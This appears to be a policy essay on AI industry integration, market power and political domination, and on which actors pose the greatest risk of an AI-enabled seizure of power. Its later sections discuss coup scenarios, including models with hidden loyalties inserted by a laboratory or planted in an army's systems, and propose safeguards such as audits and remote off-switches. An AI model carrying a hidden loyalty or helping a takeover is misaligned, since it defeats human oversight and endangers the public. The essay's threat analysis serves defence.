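The clearest benefit is that no outside supplier can refuse to serve the company. In the earlier example of a lab and its host, the host could more than double the rent by threatening to disconnect the lab. If one company owned both, a higher rent would only move money between two of its divisions.

A full-stack company can also pay for losses in one layer with profits from another. SpaceX's AI revenue more than tripled to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $1.6 billion from new cloud contracts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its AI division still lost $1.5 billion, according to The Verge's *SpaceX made more revenue as an AI company than a space company*. An independent developer would have had to raise that money from investors or lenders. Google had an even better source of funds in its search business, which paid for years of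 AI research before there was much to sell.

Integration also gives a company a reason to treat its competitors worse than itself. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a developer that sells model access to companies whose applications compete with its own. It can give them slower or less reliable service without raising its price. In his model, the developer serves itself better than its rivals when:

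α × m × s × (1 − s + r) > p × ρ × η ÷ q

The left side is the developer's gain from attracting users to its own application, where α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m is the profit margin, s is the developer's share of users and r is each rival's share. The right side is the income the developer loses from access fees. Each rival pays p, receives service of quality q and stays a customer with probability ρ, and η measures how strongly ρ responds to q.

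Suppose α is 0.6, m is 10, s is 0.4 and r is 0.1, which makes the left side 1.68. If p is 2, ρ and q are both 0.8 and η is 0.5, the right side is 1. The left side is larger, so the company would profit from giving rivals worse service. If customers were twice as sensitive to quality, the right side would be 2, and the company would no longer profit from doing so.

Besanson judged in April 2026 that Google and OpenAI had the most to gain from such discrimination. This ranking is rough, because he chose many of the inputs by judgement and assumed a single supplier. His analysis also covers a developer that withholds its best model from rivals. He expects that advantage to last longer, because competition among ordinary models does not erode it. OpenAI posed this kind of threat when it refused to give Cursor its newest model after SpaceX bought the tool.

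Finally, the same leaders control the chips, cloud, models and distribution. According to SpaceX's filing, Musk's shares, many of which carry ten votes each, let him decide any matter that needs shareholder approval. Google's founders hold more than half of the votes in its parent company, and Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of Meta's. This control comes from the companies' share structures, so a company that owns all four layers could have dispersed owners, but most existing ones don't.

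### Why the integrated companies have not won

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, yet both were slightly ahead of Google on Epoch AI's general index in October 2026, and both released stronger models in November. Google has not dominated sales to other software companies either. Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Google had 21 per cent of the revenue from selling model access in December 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had 67 per cent.

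Integration seems to have helped Google catch up, but it did not give the company a lasting lead. Google was only three points behind in October, and its launch of Gemini 3 in November 2025 had worried OpenAI enough for Sam Altman to declare a "code red" and move staff onto ChatGPT.

SpaceX is much stronger evidence that owning the layers is not enough. It had filled Colossus 1 with several types of chip, which made it hard to train Grok there. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) also mentions delays in the connections to the company's other data centres. SpaceX moved the training to Colossus 2 and rented most of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

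Huxiu reports that the team that did Grok's initial training shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to mid-May 2026. xAI had also spent months training its coding model on Claude's answers. After Anthropic cut off xAI's access, some engineers reportedly kept using Claude through personal accounts and a reseller. xAI used Claude in this way even though it had some of the world's largest data centres and rented compute to Anthropic.

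By November, SpaceX made more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Musk told technical staff to pay more attention to revenue per chip than to benchmarks. SpaceX had disbanded the team behind Grok's image tools, but planned to spend $74 billion on new facilities in Texas and Arizona. It also discussed leasing compute to Microsoft over the summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

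When an integrated company uses its own compute, it gives up the rent that rivals would pay for it. If SpaceX took back the chips it rents to Google and used them for Grok, it would lose $920 million a month in rent. An integrated company can refuse to supply its rivals, but it earns more by renting compute to them when they make better use of it.

Integration can also lock a company into its own model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a merged developer and deployer with two separate companies. The merged company pays no licence fee for its model, so it has more reason to adapt its products to it. But if it must use that model, it misses the gains from switching to a better one. Microsoft has less of this problem because it offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside its own cheaper ones.

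A company that owns many businesses also gives governments more ways to put pressure on it. American or European authorities have found that Google broke competition law in advertising, app stores, phone software and search. SpaceX needs federal approval to use radio spectrum and launch rockets, and its secure satellite service won more than $6 billion in US government contracts in one quarter, according to SiliconANGLE.

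However, the government can depend on the company too. When President Trump threatened Musk's contracts in June 2025, Musk said SpaceX would retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts. He withdrew the threat within hours.

### Investment without a merger

Cloud companies can get some of the benefits of integration by investing in a developer. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff described the terms of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, so part of the money came back as revenue. The agreements gave the cloud companies various rights to be consulted, to share in revenue and to see sensitive technical or business information. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to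 get computing resources.

Merger law has done little about these partnerships, because it applies mainly when a buyer gains enough influence over another company. Britain's competition authority decided that none of the three partnerships qualified for a full merger investigation. It found that Anthropic's British business was too small for Amazon's deal to qualify, that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but not control. The European Commission also concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

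Those conclusions are reasonable but incomplete. Anthropic's partners mainly hold non-voting stock, and Anthropic has several hosts, but a cloud company can have leverage through a contract without any voting rights. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that customers may choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. Competition among those models would then offer little protection if that supplier cut them off.

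Investing in a rival also changes a cloud company's incentives. Google competes with Anthropic, but it also profits from Anthropic's success as an investor and cloud host. Ramzanali and Thayer argue that this weakens the competitive pressure on Google. Google's financial interest also gives it a reason to keep Anthropic running. The US Justice Department originally wanted a court to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025.

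### Google's defaults in court

Google used its Android app store to secure distribution for its search engine and browser. It gave phone makers the store without charge, but required them to install Chrome and put Google's search box on the home screen. That requirement was part of the government's case over Google's search monopoly. A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had kept the monopoly illegally by paying to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Those payments had reached $26.3 billion a year by 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

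The judge's remedies, which last six years, cover generative AI products as well as search. Google may still pay to be the default, but its partners must be free to change the default every year. Google must give qualified competitors, which can include AI developers that plan to compete in search, a copy of some of its search index and certain data about users' searches. It must also supply them with search results for five years, though in the first year a competitor can use these for at most 40 per cent of its queries.

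The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, and the government has not appealed that decision. It is instead asking for a ban on Google's payments to be the default. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, state officials say that without a ban, Google could use its illegal gains to "buy tomorrow's defaults". The judge had worried that a ban would hurt browser and phone companies, and thought AI developers could afford to compete for defaults. But in January 2026 Apple chose Gemini to power Siri, which gave Google another important route to users in the AI market, where competition was supposed to limit its power.

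Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole search monopoly judgment, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A break-up looks unlikely soon. After another judge left Google's advertising technology business intact, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that all three federal attempts to break up large technology companies had failed.

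### One company or an alliance

An alliance of specialists can cover every layer that a full-stack company does. For example, a developer might train a model on a cloud company's computers and reach users through a phone maker. But the allies have to negotiate before they can act, while the head of a full-stack company can give an order. SpaceX's first Memphis data centre took less than four months to build, and Google could reach billions of people at once when it put AI answers at the top of its search results.

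Google's researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, yet ChatGPT took the company by surprise five years later. Integration helps a company distribute a product quickly but may not help it decide what to build. An alliance can also move fast when its members agree, as when Apple, Google and Amazon all dropped Parler within days.

The number of companies whose leaders must agree matters more when an order is improper. Suppose an executive wants to train a model for an illegal purpose and release it to the public, and the leaders of any one company have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing. If the plan needs three independent companies, the chance that all three agree is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. If it needs only one full-stack company, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

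The alliance provides less protection if one government can threaten all three companies, or if they all profit from the plan. Its members also cannot refuse to help with a plan they don't know about, and a host may see only a large training run. A full-stack company, though, has no outside host to notice even the training run.

Employees can refuse work whether one company owns the full stack or several companies split it, but in a full-stack company they all answer to the same leaders. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

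## When does market power become a capacity for political domination?

Economists define market power as the ability to keep prices above cost or to exclude competitors. Political domination is the ability to impose decisions on a whole society without effective checks. A company that owned every layer of AI production could shut out its rivals and make its customers pay more or go without, but it could not arrest people or command those who had never bought anything from it, as a ruler can.

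The word "dominant" makes it easy to confuse market power with political domination. A company could dominate the market for chatbots, and AI could soon matter to everything, without the company being able to run the country. To conclude that it could, we would also need to explain how it would get voters, officials, judges and soldiers to do what it wants. Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, credits some large corporations with more lawyers than the US Justice Department and enough money to capture most elected representatives. He writes that they lack only the powers to wage war and to detain people, though he adds that many would say they sometimes do both by proxy.

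### A monopolist, a small laboratory and an army

ASML has no rival in its most advanced machines, so it could stop a chip factory from opening, but that wouldn't let it decide whom a hospital treats or how a court rules. Its influence over the Dutch government comes partly from being a big employer. Zingales points out that a town's main employer has political influence even if it sells its products in a competitive market. If ASML tried to blackmail a government by withholding machines, the Dutch state could take over its decisions, as it did with Nexperia's.

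Suppose a laboratory with 100 employees and no products trains a model that can break into almost any computer network. Its market share is zero, so a competition authority has no reason to investigate it. Yet the laboratory could use the model to read ministers' messages or shut down a power station, and might frighten a government into giving way on a decision. It still couldn't govern, because it would have nobody to collect taxes or keep order.

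The East India Company had both a monopoly and an army, and the dates suggest that the army let it rule. In 1600 the English Crown gave it a 15-year monopoly on trade with Asia. Zingales describes how it kept the monopoly for more than two centuries. Some of its shareholders bought enough of a rival company to force a merger, and the company lent the British Treasury £3.2 million and bribed politicians. It became the effective ruler of Bengal only around 1764, after its troops had defeated the local rulers. It then monopolised the grain trade, and raised the land tax a year after a drought struck in 1769. Zingales puts the deaths in the famine at more than 10 million, though historians' estimates vary widely.

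The East India Company had a trading monopoly for about 160 years before it ruled Bengal. Parliament ended most of the monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833, but the company went on ruling much of India until 1858. In London it had to lobby, lend and bribe, because the British state had a stronger army. Its trading profits contributed to its rule in India mainly by helping to pay for its first soldiers.

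### How economic and political power reinforce each other

Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, calls his main worry the "Medici vicious circle", after the bankers who came to rule Florence. In this circle, a company uses money to get political power, then uses that power to make more money.

Market power gives a company the means to influence government. Its profits pay for lobbyists, and officials have good reason to believe it will still be there to hire them later. Zingales notes that during the 2008 financial crisis, a hint of a future job at Citigroup was worth little because the bank might not survive, while JPMorgan Chase looked dependable. AI companies can hint at future jobs too. OpenAI hired a former US Army secretary in 2026, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon, though that doesn't prove the prospect of a job influenced anything he did in office.

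Market power also gives a company a motive to influence politics, because it has more to lose if politicians turn against it. A small company in a competitive industry has less reason to pay for a favourable law, because it would have to share the benefit with all its rivals.

Companies spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million on it in 2014, which was 0.02 per cent of its revenue by Zingales's figures. He argues that one should judge corporate power by its results rather than by spending, just as nobody would measure the Mafia's influence by the bribes it pays. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission once concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, but the commissioners dropped the case. Google's employees and associates visited the White House 427 times in less than seven years, and Zingales wonders whether those visits helped. If they did,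 they only delayed enforcement, because the Justice Department later sued Google over search and won.

Zingales thinks corporations mostly want political allies on specific issues and don't much care which party governs. Such allies give them influence over rules, which is far less than political domination. Donald Trump won in 2016 without the endorsement or money of any of the 100 largest American corporations.

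Countries can also break the circle. The United States banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened its antitrust law in 1914, and broke up some of the largest concentrations of corporate power during the New Deal. Whether a country can do this depends on how independent its courts and media are, how candidates raise money, and what the public believes about big business.

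AIER, an American free-market institute, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking control of corporations in practice. Nvidia's agreement to hand over part of its Chinese revenue is a good example of this. But Zingales warns that a state can be too strong, and he describes regimes in which rulers grant monopolies to their friends. The objection is still useful, because money and political power can also reinforce each other when the politician is in charge.

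### What AI money did in the 2026 elections

AI companies' executives and investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*) and also spent money on state elections (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

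The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million.

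The two networks fought hardest over one seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still lost the Democratic primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Lasher told the AI companies he wouldn't take his cues "from either of you", Fortune (2026) reported.

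After that the networks grew cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most the industry spent on a candidate in such a race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day.

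Before the general election, CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, but super PACs can improve their record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, a model for the AI groups, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that in the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, crypto and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, with crypto money making up most of the total.

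The money's effect is hard to judge because nobody knows how the races would have gone without it. A politician who fears a well-funded opponent may also drop a bill, which election results would not show. By Zingales's criterion, a better measure would be whether Congress passes the single national standard that Leading the Future wants, which would override laws like New York's.

The industry could afford more. Anthropic took in about $79 million in revenue every 15 hours in the second quarter of 2026. But more money might not have helped Graham, whose opponent was using the money against her. This route to power also requires wealth rather than market power, since some of the largest donors were investors who don't sell AI models.

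### Dependence, information and force

A company could also try to gain power over a government without winning elections:

| Route | What the company needs | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of public services | A service the government cannot replace in time | An order to supply, or seizure |
| Control of information | A large audience with few other sources | Competing sources, and people who notice the slant |
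| Coercion | Weapons or hacking tools, and people or machines to use them | The state's stronger forces |

Market power contributes to political domination mainly by making a government dependent on a company. If a benefits agency ran entirely on one company's model, the company could probably get a higher price or a weaker regulation by threatening to withdraw the model. It could not use the same threat to take power, for example by getting an election cancelled, because the more a company demands, the more the government gains by seizing its property or arresting its managers.

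A company's control of information depends more on its share of what people read and hear than on its share of AI revenue. Zingales argues that freedom from corporate censorship is as important as freedom from government censorship, and that the danger is greatest in small countries where a few families own the media. A popular AI assistant could hold a similar position in many countries at once, but only if its users stopped checking its answers against other sources.

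Coercion is the form of political domination that depends least on market power. A company can be the only seller of a product and own no weapons, while the small laboratory with the hacking model had a means of coercion but no customers.

### Why the market for models might concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) explains why a few companies may end up selling most of the world's AI. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while each additional use costs little. Suppose training costs $10 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. Over one year, a company with a billion customers spends $20 per customer, while a company with 100 million spends $110. The larger company can therefore charge a price at which the smaller one would lose money.

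A developer can also sell the same model for editing text, checking code and giving health advice, which spreads the training cost over many industries. Spending on compute for frontier models grew about threefold a year for 15 years, so fewer companies can afford to compete. Talented researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute, and companies with popular online services have data that others can't get. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a loop in which a big technology company uses its cloud and data to build better models, which then bring in more data.

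Yet Korinek and Vipra also show how quickly a lead can disappear. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and many observers thought the leaders' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. In late 2026, three American companies were still close together at the top. High fixed costs have kept the leading group small but haven't reduced it to one company.

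Korinek and Vipra then consider AI that could do any cognitive task a human can. They argue that the market for models would become the entire economy, and that concentration in it would probably bring "unprecedented accumulation of power". That conclusion depends more on what the AI can do than on how many companies sell it. A monopoly in today's chatbots would be a serious problem for competition policy, but AI that could replace every official and soldier would be a political danger even if three companies shared the market.

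### Courts, competitors, taxes and police

Courts can void a company's contracts, break it up or send its executives to prison, if officials carry out the orders. Companies also use the courts against the state. After an American business group sued, a court struck down a rule that would have helped large shareholders nominate directors, because the regulator had not compared the rule's costs and benefits. Zingales, who offered to do the analysis for free, says the regulator never tried again.

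Competitors check each other's power in politics as well as in business. Leading the Future faced a well-funded opponent because OpenAI's president and Anthropic wanted different rules. If one company had owned both laboratories, probably nobody in the industry would have paid for the other side. But competitors also share some interests, including a need for more data centres.

Taxation can reduce the profits that fund lobbying and campaigns, if voters support it. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*, reports that several billionaire-backed candidates lost in November, but that California's proposed wealth tax was also trailing. Americans who reject these candidates won't necessarily support taxing their backers. Taxes also wouldn't constrain a laboratory that had a dangerous capability but no profits.

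As a last resort, a government can send police to a data centre. A company's ownership of its chips is worth little once the police and army stop respecting it. This check on the company lasts as long as they obey the law and remain stronger than any force the company has.

### Could AI supply the missing force?

AI could, however, give a company the force that monopolists have usually lacked, as in Forethought's coup scenarios. The East India Company took decades to recruit its soldiers, and everyone could see them, whereas a developer can copy a model in hours and outsiders may not know what it can do. People could therefore go on believing that a company has only market power after it has gained the means to use force.

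The objection is right that a government needs to act before a company can defeat its police, but this is a reason to watch capabilities more closely than market shares. If a competition authority broke up a company with 60 per cent of the chatbot market and gave each successor a copy of the same hacking model, prices might fall, but more companies could attack the state. Inspectors who tested unreleased models and checked who could give those models orders would have a better chance of finding the danger, whether in a small laboratory or a giant company.

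Market power would still matter, since the profits from it can pay for the chips that run the models. Much of the force a company would need for political domination is physical, so building it would take time and be hard to hide. Hacking is the main exception, so it deserves the earliest attention.

### A test for claims of political danger

When someone claims that a company's market position makes it a political danger, it helps to ask:

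1. What could the company make people do who are not its customers, suppliers or employees? If it could only raise prices or exclude rivals, the claim is about market power.
2. Would it act through money, dependence, information or force, and does it already have what that route requires?
3. Whose cooperation would it need, and could those people refuse?
4. Who could stop it, and would they find out in time?
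5. Would the danger remain if the company lost half its market share? If so, competition policy alone won't remove it.

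## How does each answer change which actor is the greatest risk?

If having the best model confers decisive power, the greatest risk comes from the heads of a few laboratories, followed by any official who can take control of what they build. If compute confers it, the greatest risk probably comes from the governments that license chip exports and can order a cloud company to drop a customer, followed by Nvidia and the big cloud companies. If deployment confers it, the greatest risk comes from governments, because they can use police and courts to act on a model's output, followed by platforms with huge audiences.

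These rankings concern each actor's ability to rule a society, which is different from the ability to overcharge it. They don't cover which actors would want to try to rule.

### What published rankings assume

Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. It doesn't strictly rank them, but considers project leaders the greatest risk for hidden loyalties in AI systems, because they could insert them without anyone else knowing. It assumes that power comes from directing very capable AI, either by building it or by commanding it once an army or ministry has adopted it. It therefore leaves out chip and cloud companies, unless they also run an AI project. Two of the three authors did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks. They had no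 product to sell, but people who study a danger have some professional interest in others taking it seriously.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei is most worried about China's Communist Party, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and lastly AI companies like his own. He looks for actors that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression. AI companies have data centres, frontier models and expertise, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would need to build would be illegal or look extremely suspicious.

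Amodei ranks governments that only host data centres third on his list. Such a government can run frontier models but can't improve them. He still ranks it above the companies that can, because it could seize the data centres and use the AI inside them for its own ends. He evidently thinks that control of a state matters more than a lead in models.

Anthropic would benefit from some of Amodei's advice. He wants chip sales to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are, to stop, and he wants AI supplied to the armed forces of democracies, which are among its customers. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to rank AI companies. But he asks for close scrutiny of them, and a month later he risked a lot of business by refusing the Pentagon's terms. His reasons for ranking companies last may weaken as AI replaces the employees who could object to an order. Axios' *Behind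 the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was already doing 90 per cent of the programming behind Anthropic's products when the essay came out.

The list also combines repression at home with conquest abroad, and the two risks could rank the actors differently. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. The American government is the one best placed to watch and arrest someone in Ohio, so that person would rank China first only if they expected it to use AI against other countries.

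Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, trusted the American state much more than the laboratories. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that if private companies developed superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), a single chief executive could quite plausibly overthrow the US government. He argued that the government's checks, including courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, had lasted for centuries, while the laboratories' special governance arrangements had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days. He predicted that the government would be running some kind of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that turned out well.

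His argument has a serious weakness. The long record of American institutions comes from a government staffed by humans, and AI could replace the generals who refuse orders.

Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he launched an AI investment fund alongside his essays. Such a fund attracts investors who expect very fast progress, which his ranking also depends on. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund lost 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Aschenbrenner's letter to investors backed Anthropic and predicted that Nvidia would lose its protection from competitors, so he now has a financial interest in developers gaining on the leading chip supplier.

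Mihir Kshirsagar, a Princeton policy researcher, comes closest to ranking infrastructure owners as the greatest risk, since he treats developers as the cloud companies' subordinate partners. This assumes that developers can't easily leave their hosts. As an academic, he has no obvious commercial stake in the answer. However, he is asking who will capture the industry's wealth. Showing that cloud companies are also a political danger would require further evidence, for example that a government couldn't function without a particular one.

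### Four scenarios

These writers disagree partly because they imagine different futures. The table below ranks actors by how plausibly they could impose their decisions on a democracy that has its own AI industry. The rankings are judgements, and a single fact could change any of them.

| Scenario | Greatest risk | Second | What would reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory gains a fast, exclusive lead | The laboratory's leaders | The head of government | Officials already control who can use the laboratory's internal models |
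| Models are nearly equal and compute is scarce | The head of government | The leaders of the largest cloud companies | Only the cloud companies' staff can run the state's essential systems, and they side with their employers |
| Models and compute are abundant | The head of government | The leaders of the largest platform | Officials still need staff who can refuse, while most voters get their news from one company's assistant |
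| The government declares a national emergency | The head of government | The leaders of the laboratory that supplies it | The laboratory has hidden a loyalty in the army's models |

A laboratory is the greatest risk only if its lead in AI grows faster than officials can find out about it. The government starts with far more force and can cut the power to a data centre, so the leads of a few weeks that developers had in 2026 would not be enough. If officials already control access to the internal models, the head of government is the greater risk, because that person has both the lead in AI and control of the police.

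When compute is scarce, the big cloud companies have more immediate leverage than Nvidia because they hold the chips. A government can give orders to all of these companies, but its orders would be much less useful if the police and tax authorities depended on a company whose engineers refused to cooperate with the state.

Abundance would remove most of the laboratories' advantage but not the government's. Amodei argues that even if several countries had equally strong AI and none could conquer the others, each could still repress its own people. In his example, American law would probably allow the government to record every conversation in public. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out who was disloyal. Citizens with good models of their own might notice this, but they still couldn't free people the government had imprisoned.

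An emergency is most likely to favour the government if it begins with espionage. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), China has almost certainly penetrated all of America's frontier laboratories. The study also cites a recommendation to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a "Manhattan Project" to build AI as capable as humans, though the leading laboratories were still separate companies in December 2026. A president who discovered a major theft from a laboratory could use existing emergency powers and classify much of what followed, making it harder for courts and legislators to intervene. The laboratory's leaders would be the second-greatest risk because the government would still need their researchers to improve the models.

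The head of government ranks as the greatest risk in three of the four scenarios because the table gives a lot of weight to a state's existing police and army. Aschenbrenner would give them less weight because he expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, today's balance of force is a poor guide to which actor is most dangerous, and the scenario with an exclusive lead deserves most of the attention.

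### When two holders work together

A laboratory has the models and the people who understand them, and a government has legal authority, soldiers and the power to keep secrets, so each can supply what the other lacks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a president acting alone would succeed in 5% of attempts to seize power, a laboratory's chief executive in 2%, and the two together in 40%. If whoever wanted to try could persuade the other only 25% of the time, seeking a partner would still succeed 10% of the time (0.25 × 0.40), twice the president's rate alone. This calculation ignores the fact that anyone who refuses becomes a witness.

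The partner may not know about the plan. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state puts all frontier AI development under a new agency on national security grounds and keeps the best models for himself. He uses them to win elections and watch his opponents, then carries out a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign government and claims emergency powers. The researchers who built the models might have believed throughout that they were defending their country.

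A laboratory that teams up with a cloud company gets much of the independence of a full-stack company. The two would still have no police, so they would rank below the government in most scenarios. But in the scenario with an exclusive lead, they would be more dangerous than the laboratory alone.

Aschenbrenner thought the national project might be a joint venture of the big cloud companies, the laboratories and the government. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Such a venture would put the main compute, the best models and the state's authority under one command. He thought Congress would have to be involved, both to approve trillions of dollars in spending and to act as a check on the project.

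Partnerships can also protect people from a stronger actor. Anthropic and a federal court together stopped the administration from extending the Pentagon's ban to the whole government. A coalition is most dangerous when its members would otherwise have checked each other, so an alliance between a president and the only frontier laboratory would be worse than one between two competing laboratories.

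### Matching the remedy to the ranking

People who fear different actors want different remedies, and most of these shift some power to somebody else:

| Actor feared most | Remedy | Who might gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Audits, and sharing their strongest models with outsiders | Officials who receive the models |
| Laboratories | Discouraging them from designing their own chips | Nvidia and other chip suppliers |
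| Compute owners | More suppliers, and rules that guarantee equal access | Laboratories |
| One's own government | Limits on surveillance and automated weapons | Developers, if the limits are only in their contracts |
| China's government | Export controls | American officials and AI companies |

Forethought wants laboratories to let independent auditors inspect their models and training data, and ideally their training code. It also recommends sharing different abilities with different people. Most people would get AI that is good at political strategy, or at least all the political parties would if public release were too dangerous. Those defending critical systems would get hacking tools first, and several government bodies would oversee military research. If a laboratory gave its strongest model only to the president's office, the laboratory would no longer have exclusive access, but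 the president might have an even more dangerous advantage over everyone else. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties to be told what the models can do.

Forethought also suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips, so that decisions don't all end up inside one company. Anyone who worries most about compute suppliers should want the opposite, because an AI company with its own chip design depends less on Nvidia. OpenAI's first chip, due by the end of 2026, is therefore a step in the wrong direction if AI companies are the greatest risk, but a useful safeguard if compute suppliers are.

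Rules that guarantee equal access to compute have a similar drawback. They would stop a cloud company from denying compute to a competing developer, but they would also make it harder for the company to cut off a developer that was doing something dangerous. Lawmakers could allow an exception for emergencies, but whoever decided what counted as an emergency, probably the government, would then have the power to shut down a laboratory.

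Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda by governments entirely illegitimate. He supports new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment, because existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. He also wants to prevent a handful of people from being able to command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

If such limits are in a contract, the developer can waive them or use them as leverage in negotiations. Forethought favors contracts partly because a government can't rewrite them on its own, but a government can switch suppliers, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic. A law would bind officials whichever model they bought, as long as courts could find out what the officials were doing.

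Amodei calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks that keeping them from China may be the most important thing the United States can do. But export controls also let American officials decide which companies and countries get compute. Someone who considers China the greatest danger may gladly accept that, while someone more afraid of the White House should at least want Congress and the courts to supervise the export licences.

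A single national project has the largest side effect of any remedy, because nobody outside the project would have the skill to audit it and the army would depend on one supplier. Forethought accepts that it could also slow the race between laboratories, fund more safety work and protect models better from theft. If a government creates such a project anyway, Forethought recommends that it partner with companies rather than nationalise them, license several companies to adapt and sell the models, and require legislative approval for senior appointments.

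Some precautions make sense under more than one ranking. If an army buys AI from several independent developers, no single laboratory can control all its weapons through a hidden loyalty. If different officers command different groups of weapons, a president or general who wants to use them all in a coup has to persuade many people. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch for automated weapons that works regardless of how the model behaves. The switch could stop a coup by a president or a laboratory, but anyone who stole control of it could disarm the country.
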